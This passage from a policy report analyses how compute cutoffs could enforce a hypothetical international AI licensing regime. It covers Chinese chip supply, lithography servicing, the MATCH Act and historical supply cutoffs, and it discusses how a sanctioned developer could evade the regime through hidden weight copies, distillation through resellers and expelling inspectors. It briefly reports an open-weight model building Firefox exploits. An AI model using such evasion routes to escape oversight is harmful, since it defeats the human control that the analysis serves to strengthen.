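These times are optimistic because they are based on old Nvidia chips and new Huawei chips sharing one training run, which works badly in practice. If the developer had to train on the new chips alone, the run would take 39 months at 60,000 chips a year, no faster than using the old fleet, and 14 months at 500,000 a year.

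A small diversion would therefore give the developer more chips for experiments and serving users, but might not speed up its largest run. A large diversion could make that run feasible within about a year, but it would take half of Huawei's output away from its other Chinese customers, including companies that had lost rented chips abroad under the American rule of November 2026.

### Factories that depend on foreign service

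The enforcing states could try to reduce this output by targeting the machines that make the chips. China relies on just 343 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu 2026). Most come from the Dutch company ASML, which made 70 percent of its 2024 DUV sales to Chinese buyers, Fedasiuk and Torres report. Chinese companies stocked up in the two years after the first American controls, and the Netherlands did not extend its own controls to more of these machines until September 2024.

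These machines need constant maintenance. The lasers that supply their light wear out, and engineers have to recalibrate the machines and replace parts. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to do this work. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months. American rules already bar the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still can.

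Estimates of what would happen without this service vary widely. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected machines would stop within a year. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the restrictions, claims they could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years".

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and the factories could hire them at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV laser normally comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorized vendors already sell copies of many parts.

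SMIC has continued to expand without American companies servicing its equipment, which suggests that Chinese engineers can keep many kinds of machine running. But those companies mainly make equipment for etching, depositing and measuring material. Chinese toolmakers' etching and deposition equipment is close to the standard that advanced chips require, while their lithography equipment is much further behind. If ASML's lithography machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China might be crippled for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

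Even then, the government could reserve the last working machines for one developer. Suppose 35 percent of dies work, as in the earlier example, and a fifth of packages fail. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would need about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. The hypothetical developer's 60,000 H100-equivalents a year would need fewer than 500 wafers a month. SMIC could lose most of its lithography machines and still supply the developer if it kept at least one complete production line and stopped making other products, such as phone chips.

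Memory factories would be a better target, because China has no such surplus of HBM. Supplying the developer with 60,000 H100-equivalents a year would take half of the HBM that Chinese factories can provide to Huawei in 2026. But CXMT prepared for a cutoff by stockpiling years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and it can still buy equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections in HBM. A cutoff aimed at CXMT would therefore need Japan's help at least as much as the Netherlands'.

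### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon restrict this servicing. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would write existing controls on chipmaking equipment into law, so that a president could not lift them alone. It would also give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match the American rules. If they failed to, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

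The U.S. Senate bill, as first introduced, called for a policy of refusing permission to service machines at the listed factories. Negotiators have since softened this. Faisal reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), offered in June, took the same approach. It allowed 240 days before the American controls would apply, with one possible 60-day extension, and would have expired after five years.

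The MATCH Act is the third chip bill due to be added to the annual defense act, and its deadline and expiry date could still change before Congress passes the package.

The Dutch government objects to American rules that reach Dutch companies. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the proposed MATCH Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

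A permission requirement would be more useful to an international regime than a ban. The United States could let ASML keep servicing Chinese factories while China's developers followed the rules, then stop it after a revocation. A ban would give up this leverage in advance. But the bill is meant to hold back China's chip industry as a whole, so American officials might refuse permission from the start.

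The long notice period is also a weakness. Chinese companies obtained 7 million stacks of HBM in a month, so they could stockpile large numbers of lasers and spare parts in 150 or 240 days. The June amendment required officials who granted an extension to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

### Do cutoffs speed up self-sufficiency?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in that conclusion, but some evidence supports it. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion. War on the Rocks reports that quarterly sales at the Chinese etching company AMEC rose 41 percent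 in the year after the American controls of October 2022.

But China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before those controls. The planners of its Made in China 2025 program, launched in 2015, wanted Chinese companies to produce immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Progress has been slower than planned. In October 2026 Chiu wrote that a Chinese immersion machine might reach leading chipmakers later in the year, but the technology was not ready for production. China has reportedly built an EUV prototype, which will not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

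The controls may have both increased China's effort and made the work harder, so missed targets do not show what would have happened without controls. Huawei's spending is also weak evidence of independence, because the company spent much of the money on foreign machines.

Controls on finished chips have different effects from controls on what a chip factory needs. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers help it improve its software. A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or lithography machines reduces the number of chips Huawei can sell and brings it no new customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone.

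Beijing seems to see this difference. It kept most H200s out of the country to protect its chip industry, but in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM. It is unlikely to have asked for this if it thought the controls were helping Chinese memory makers catch up.

Ending service is harder to classify. It would deprive Chinese factories of machines they need now, but give Chinese toolmakers and parts suppliers new customers. Chiu disagrees with Dassen and argues that continued service by foreign companies speeds up China's development of its own lithography tools. In the first few years after service ended, Chinese suppliers would have little to offer, so output would probably fall. But over a decade, guaranteed customers might help those suppliers more than the loss of foreign service hurt them. Many people interpret Huawei's recovery after it was blacklisted in 2019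 this way.

A cutoff of machines and memory therefore suits a short dispute better than a long one. If the enforcing states expected the developer's government to give in within two or three years, they could accept that Chinese toolmaking would later advance somewhat faster. They would have to plan for China eventually being able to make good AI chips without them if they expected to maintain the cutoff indefinitely.

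### Countries without a complete chip industry

The United States also lacks a complete supply chain, but it is closer to one than China is. It has Nvidia's designs, Micron's HBM and TSMC's plants in Arizona. Its main weakness is lithography, since the Arizona plants rely on ASML's EUV machines. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing them, but ASML needs light sources that Cymer makes in California, so Washington could retaliate by halting ASML's production.

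A state with no advanced factories could not build an AI chip industry in time to save its developer. Each EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million, and only ASML sells them. Older machines would not be enough either. SMIC needed years of practice to make advanced chips with them, and a new factory would still need HBM. Malaysia, for example, already packages and tests many chips for foreign companies, but that work is of little use for AI without advanced logic dies and memory.

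Such a state would have to import chips from a friendly power. To provide 60,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would have to send about 119,000 Ascend 950s. They would cost about $2.4 billion at $20,000 each, which is Epoch AI's guess at the price of the 950DT. The developer would also have to move its work from CUDA to CANN and depend on Huawei for repairs, so Beijing could then cut the developer off.

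In 2026 the shipment would take 7 percent of Huawei's output, which Chinese developers are already waiting for. Beijing would have to care a good deal about the other government to ask its own companies to give up that much. Under Epoch AI's optimistic projection for 2030, the shipment would take half a percent or less.

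## What can the developer still do with models it has already trained?

The hypothetical developer lost its license because it trained a model without approval, so the disputed model already exists. Outsiders can withhold chips, cloud computing and repairs, but the developer can keep running the model, adapt it to new tasks and copy it as often as it likes.

### Why outsiders cannot recall the weights

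A model's weights are ordinary computer files. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in less than half an hour. The regime could order the developer to delete every copy, but inspectors could not rule out a copy on a hidden hard drive. If the developer has published the weights, people around the world have copies too.

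License keys would not stop the developer from running models it has already trained, because they lock only the chips built to need them, and the weights can run on any chip with enough memory and suitable software. For example, DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and Tao notes that an open-source project lists support for it on several Huawei systems. A company that loses its Nvidia chips can therefore move the model to Chinese chips without retraining it.

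Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are about the size of a short word. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on one takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that many Chinese models save further computing with a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the parameters for each token.

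Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, so training used as much computing as 45 billion answers. These numbers are illustrative but realistic. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American model with published weights, and Ergo apparently has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token.

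The enforcing states would have to take away almost every chip to stop such a model from running at all. Developers can compress the weights by storing them as less precise numbers, a method called quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters fit into 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them could hold the model. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Chan mentions research showing that very low precision makes models worse, but the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to run at 4 bits.

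### How many agents could 10,000 chips run?

The developer might want to run its model as a large number of agents, each working through a task in many steps. With 40 billion active parameters, each token takes

2 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations

An H100's rated speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but a chip that is generating text achieves much less. If it achieves a tenth of that, 10,000 chips produce

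(10,000 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ÷ (8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 12.5 million tokens a second

At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for 250,000 agents, using only a tenth of the developer's domestic fleet.

The calculation counts only arithmetic, and memory can lower the result a good deal. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves 280 for a record of what each agent has read and written so far. If an agent on a long task needs 7 gigabytes, the sixteen chips can serve 40 agents, and 10,000 chips can serve 25,000. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would raise this to about 70,000. The chips also have to reread much of their memory for every token, which may keep each agent below 50 tokens a second.

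Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the lower figures are closer to the truth. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion with cheap models. At recent growth rates, the world would add about 115 million H100-equivalents in that time. The upper bound would then be about 17 agents per H100-equivalent, and 100 million agents would be about one per H100-equivalent. By comparison, the example has 25 agents per chip without the memory limit and 2.5 with it.

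Even 25,000 agents running around the clock would put in as many hours as 105,000 people working 40 hours a week. How much they accomplished would depend on the model.

The developer would still fall behind its licensed competitors in how many agents it can run, and faster than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that continued for two years, the world could run 21 times as many agents with seven times the computing power. A developer with old chips would miss most of that improvement.

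### What the developer would run short of

The developer can still make small improvements to an existing model with little compute. In fine-tuning, it continues training the model on a limited set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. The next table estimates how long each method would take for a model with the same 40 billion active parameters. It assumes that chips generate text at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and train at the faster speed used for the illustrative run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

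| Work | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4 minutes | Seconds |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million attempts of 20,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 hours | A few minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 months | 29 hours |
| Next-generation model | 10<sup>28</sup> | 320 years | 3.2 years |

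If memory limits made text generation ten times slower, the six hours would become about two days and the 29 hours more than nine days, and both would still be practical.

The memory limit would hamper large experiments more. Developers rarely get reinforcement learning right the first time. Trying a hundred versions of the larger run would take all 100,000 chips four months without the memory limit, and more than two and a half years with it. The developer would have to test most ideas on a small scale and hope that they also worked on a large one.

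Wide deployment would compete for the same chips. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. If all 100,000 chips served only these users, each person would get between half a minute and five minutes of the model's time a day, depending on memory limits. The shortage would probably get worse, since Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

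A government that wanted the research to continue could let the developer's service to the public deteriorate. This would cost a Chinese developer little revenue, and far less than it would cost an American one, because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

Two Chinese companies offered early evidence in November 2026 of how partial restrictions affect developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of an existing 750-billion-parameter model, but its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the new American rule on rented chips could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot, which trains its models on chips it rents abroad,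 expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of those chips.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Z.ai is the only source for the claim that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Neither company had lost all its compute. Still, the results match the table, because Z.ai improved an old model on schedule while its large new one was delayed.

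### Learning from a stronger model

Z.ai was also delayed by trouble with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Distillation suits a developer that is short of chips because the hardest computation runs on somebody else's chips. Once a team has paid for an answer to a difficult question, it can reuse that answer in training many times.

Training a model on another model's answers can take very little data. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. Commercial campaigns are much larger. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each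 exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 1,000 H100s could train the 40-billion-parameter example on all of them in about three hours, so a chip embargo would hardly interfere with this kind of training.

People disagree about how much distillation achieves. An American official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with the US. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was just one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan thinks distillation helps only up to a point, and *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts partly credit efficiency.

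Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, sided with the official in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation in September 2026. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Some details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers to settle the dispute, and the companies that could do so have little reason to publish the result.

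American companies and officials tried several ways to stop distillation in 2026. By April the leading developers were sharing information about suspicious accounts. In July Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. The September advisory told American companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, pool what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake could also get worse answers.

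These defenses seem to have had some effect. A person familiar with Z.ai said that better safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late, and a person familiar with Moonshot said they had slowed its work. But Moonshot responded by turning to Google's and Meta's models. Chinese companies also reach American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. To deny the developer this kind of help, the enforcing states would need every company with a leading model to take part, and the developer could still try to get access through resellers.

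### Starting from a published model

The developer can avoid these defenses by using a model with open weights, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as trained weights that anyone may download and run. The developer needs no account to run a downloaded model, and no company monitors its questions. It can fine-tune the model or train its own model on the outputs. Generating as much text as in the Moonshot example would take 1,000 H100s about ten hours, or several days with the memory limit. The enforcing states could ask licensed developers to stop publishing weights, but that would not affect weights already published.

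How much this helps depends on how good open models are. Raschka measured their lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete and quotes Epoch AI's average for general capabilities. Barry tested cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

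| Measure | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, best American open model (Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average lag | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, best open model (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

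The differences are partly due to the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed, so using a single set of benchmarks across several years can mislead. The true lag is probably also longer than these numbers, because closed developers often have better models that they have not released.

More importantly for a cutoff, Chinese companies produced their open models while they could rent chips abroad and distill American models. A developer that could do neither might not keep pace. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. CNBC, which Tao cites, reported that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

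According to Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, and that length doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a developer that started level with the open models and made no progress for a year could handle tasks only about an eighth as long as the best closed models could. It would keep the abilities it started with, though, and could switch to a better open model whenever someone published one.

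Open models matter most to a state with no leading developers, because it could start from a Chinese or American model only a few months old. An American developer would gain little from them, because American companies already have the best closed models. If one of those companies were sanctioned, its foreign rivals could learn more from its models than it could from theirs.

### Getting more from the same chips

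Because better algorithms keep reducing the operations that a given capability requires, a developer short of chips can finish a large run sooner by starting it later, as long as it does not wait too long. If requirements fall by a factor *g* each year and a run would take *T* years today, the total time for a developer that waits *t* years is

total time = *t* + *T* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

For the illustrative run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, *T* is 3.2 years, or 38 months. If requirements fall threefold each year, which is the estimate in the draft treaty, the developer would finish soonest by waiting 14 months and then training for 11, a total of 25 months. The total would be 31 months if requirements only halved each year, and 16 months if they fell tenfold.

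The hidden site with 10,000 H100s would now need four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If the compute required falls threefold each year, then after three years the site could train an equally capable model in under two months. A chip limit that is safe when the cutoff begins may therefore be too loose a few years later.

Good evidence suggests that compute requirements are falling, but the rate is uncertain. Researchers estimate the rate by comparing models that differ in size and training data as well as algorithms, which makes the effect of the algorithms hard to isolate. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. But prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

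Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with much less compute, which Chan credits partly to more efficient methods. DeepSeek's "sparse attention", for example, reduces the computing and memory a model needs to take account of earlier text, and Z.ai has adopted it. A developer under a cutoff can copy such methods as long as companies publish them. But Chan also credits smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so China's record does not show how much a developer could achieve with better algorithms alone.

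A cutoff could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some improvements may show up only in large ones. The developer could use its agents to write code and suggest ideas, but testing those ideas would take chips away from the agents. Nobody knows how much the agents' work would shorten the delay, which is one reason to treat forecasts based only on chip counts as upper limits.

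### Dangers in existing models and in future ones

Some dangerous abilities need very little compute. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, on the web browser Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users. The model worked backward from those fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At rental prices from late November, $1,000 rents one Nvidia B300 chip for less than six days.

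This was a controlled test, but real defenders are under pressure too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize in October, when a wave of critical software flaws came to light. Lambert also takes the strain on security teams as a sign that they are responding.

If the regime revoked a developer license because of an ability like this, a cutoff would come too late to remove the ability and could limit only how many copies of the model ran at once. Cutting the fleet from 100,000 chips to 1,000 would reduce the maximum number of agents from 2.5 million to 25,000. That matters if the danger comes from having a huge number of agents, but hardly at all if a few are enough to find a serious flaw. The enforcing states would do better to spend the first weeks repairing vulnerable software and warning the people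 who run it.

A cutoff is much more useful if the danger lies in a model that the developer has yet to train. A training run that needs tens of thousands of chips for years takes longer with each chip that the enforcing states withhold, and they can use the extra time to negotiate or prepare. The timing of revocation therefore matters a great deal. If inspectors discover an unapproved run halfway through and the cutoff follows at once, the developer may need many more months to finish it, but if they discover it a week after it ends, the developer already has the weights.

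## What did earlier supply cutoffs do to state-backed programs?

A cutoff gives the enforcing states time to negotiate, but chip counts do not show whether the developer's government would give in. The closest evidence comes from earlier disputes in which outsiders withheld chips, software or nuclear fuel from a state-backed company or program.

| Target | What outsiders withheld | How soon it hurt | What replaced it | Did the target change course? |
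|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | American parts and software | Main operations stopped within 24 days | Nothing | Yes |
| Huawei, 2019 and 2020 | American parts, then most advanced chips | Phone sales in 2020, total revenue in 2021 | Stockpiled chips, then Chinese ones | No |
| Russia, since 2022 | Chips and other parts for weapons | Within months | Supplies through China and Hong Kong | No |
| India's Tarapur reactors, after 1974 | Enriched uranium fuel | After several years | French fuel, later Russian | No |
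| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft email, files and cloud services | At once | A local email service, until Microsoft relented | No |

### ZTE and the suspended denial order

ZTE is a partly state-owned Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of American export rules and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It had supplied American equipment to Iran, made hundreds of illegal shipments to North Korea and destroyed evidence. The settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which bars a company from receiving American goods, software and technology. BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE obeyed the rules and told the truth.

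ZTE then assured BIS that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. But it had sent no letters of reprimand, and nearly all of those employees had received their bonuses. When BIS found out, ZTE asked why it would risk a denial that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid punishing some staff. BIS was not persuaded and activated the denial on April 15, 2018, in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

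On May 9, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased. The company still had enough cash but had stopped because it could not get parts. A phone cannot be sold without its processor, and American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, according to JD Supra.

In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its whole board and senior leadership, and accepted a compliance team that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would choose and control for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on July 13, after 89 days, but BIS kept the option of imposing a new ten-year denial.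 ZTE lost 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) that year but was profitable again by the fourth quarter, according to Jiang's *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound* (2019).

The ZTE case is the best evidence that a supply cutoff can make a state-backed company obey. But the United States demanded money, new managers and compliance with export rules, and ZTE could meet those demands and stay in business. A developer whose license is revoked would have to stop building frontier AI altogether.

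Beijing also bargained for ZTE's reopening and never had to decide whether to comply with an outside demand to close the company. Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) describes the reopening as a key Chinese demand in trade talks, at a time when Washington also wanted China's help with North Korea. The settlement was therefore partly a concession to China.

### Huawei's losses and recovery

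Huawei had much more time to prepare. BIS blacklisted it in May 2019, but CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains that American companies could still sell it many chips they made outside the United States. Huawei also designed replacements with American software and had TSMC manufacture them. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to any chip made with American technology. The supply ended in September 2020, sixteen months after the blacklisting.

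By then TSMC had shipped Huawei more than two million chips for 5G base stations, according to TechCentral. People familiar with the matter expected the chips to supply Chinese phone networks through at least 2021. Barrett's *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* (2021) reports that stockpiling cut the company's cash flow by 61.5 percent, to $5.4 billion.

The stockpile could not sustain the phone business, which needed far more advanced chips than the network business. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and kept its remaining chips for network equipment and expensive phones. In 2021 its revenue from consumers fell by almost half, but revenue from network operators fell by only 7 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*. Total revenue fell by 28.6 percent.

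If a developer under a compute cutoff likewise let its public service shrink to protect its research, the enforcing states would see it losing users and might wrongly conclude that its research was suffering as badly.

In August 2023, almost three years after the full cutoff, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Huawei had hoped to sell only 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. Huawei (2026) announced annual revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, about 1 percent below its 2020 record. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reports that the loss of advanced chips and Google's Android system was still hurting the company. Huawei had meanwhile become China's largest maker of AI chips.

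This recovery is weaker evidence against cutoffs than it looks, because the United States left large gaps in this one. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved export licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and almost $42 billion for SMIC's. SMIC also needed foreign machines to make the phone's processor. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could produce fewer than a tenth of the types of equipment used in a factory that makes such chips. If suppliers had withheld the foreign machines from 2019 on, Huawei would probably have taken much longer to recover.

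But the pressure did change China's priorities. After the measures against ZTE and Huawei, the government began treating chip self-sufficiency as a matter of national security and spent more than $100 billion on it. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time to remove American companies from its supply chain. *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller, 2021) argues that wider sanctions make Chinese and foreign companies more willing to help with such efforts, since more of them stand to lose business. Widening a cutoff from one developer to its whole country has this drawback even when only the wider ban can stop diversion.

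### Chips for Russian weapons

Unlike China, Russia could not make its own replacements. Russian chip factories use technology about fifteen years behind that of the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners restricted exports of the chips and other parts Russia needed for missiles, drones and radios, but China did not join them.

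Russian buyers had stocked up before the invasion. They imported $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month in the last quarter of 2021, compared with a monthly average of $1.04 billion from January 2021 to the invasion, bne IntelliNews reports. Imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022, then returned to their prewar level. The KSE Institute (2024), a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10 percent below their level before the sanctions.

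*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares international trade data with Russian customs records for the most sensitive items, and the two sources differ on whether exports to Russia fell. The trade data show exports in 2022 and 2023 at a half to a third of their earlier level. Russian customs recorded an increase, from between $50 million and $150 million a month in 2020 and 2021 to almost $300 million in December 2023, with most of the goods coming from Hong Kong and China. The Russian records may be more accurate, because sellers have good reason to hide such exports from their own governments, as with the servers that seem to have gone from Malaysia to China.

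The controls seem to have become more effective later. KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (July 2026) found that the value of Russia's high-priority imports had been down by more than half for an extended period. Russia was also paying a premium, so the quantity must have fallen even further. China accounted for about 75 percent of the reported supply. Differences in data may explain part of the contrast with the 2023 figure.

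Even when Russia could find other suppliers, its imports became more expensive. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products. But the price index for Russian imports of all kinds rose 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022. Russia paid the higher prices and continued the war, which entered its fifth year in 2026.

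Weapons mostly use ordinary chips that many companies make, so Russia's experience probably overstates how easily a developer could replace leading AI chips. Russia could turn to China for electronics, but no third country could now supply China with AI chips on the scale that Nvidia does. Russia's case is more relevant to a state with no advanced chip industry, which might also turn to China.

### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

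The nearest parallel to chips that need new license keys is the fuel supply for the Tarapur nuclear power station, north of Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply enriched uranium for the station's two reactors until 1993, and each shipment needed an American export license. A reactor eventually stops if it receives no new fuel, much as a keyed chip stops after its last key expires.

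The United States responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, and halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The cutoff was slow. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1980, six years after the test, officials were still debating whether to send about 38 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power plant.

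By 1982 the United States had concluded that it could not keep supplying India with fuel. In July it suggested that France take over, as India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that October. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

The United States helped find a replacement because India had a strong bargaining position. If the Americans broke the contract, India could remove the used fuel at Tarapur from international inspection and extract its plutonium for any purpose. Business India (1993) reports that Washington let France supply the fuel in order to avoid this confrontation. A government whose license keys stopped arriving might likewise declare that its obligations had ended and expel the regime's inspectors. The enforcing states would then lose information about the developer when they most needed it.

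India also learned part of the process when its supplier changed. The United States had delivered finished fuel rods, but France sent uranium as a gas, so workers at a plant in Hyderabad learned to turn it into fuel and load the rods.

France stopped supplying uranium to India in 1993. Some Indian atomic energy officials thought the announcement was a ploy to make India sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). Russia later shipped fuel to India's Tarapur plant, and the United States accused Russia of breaking the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 2006 Russia agreed to supply more fuel under a clause that permits transfers to prevent a nuclear hazard, according to RFE/RL (2006). Issuers of license keys would probably want a similar exception for hospitals or power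 grids, and an issuer friendly to the developer's government could apply it more broadly than intended.

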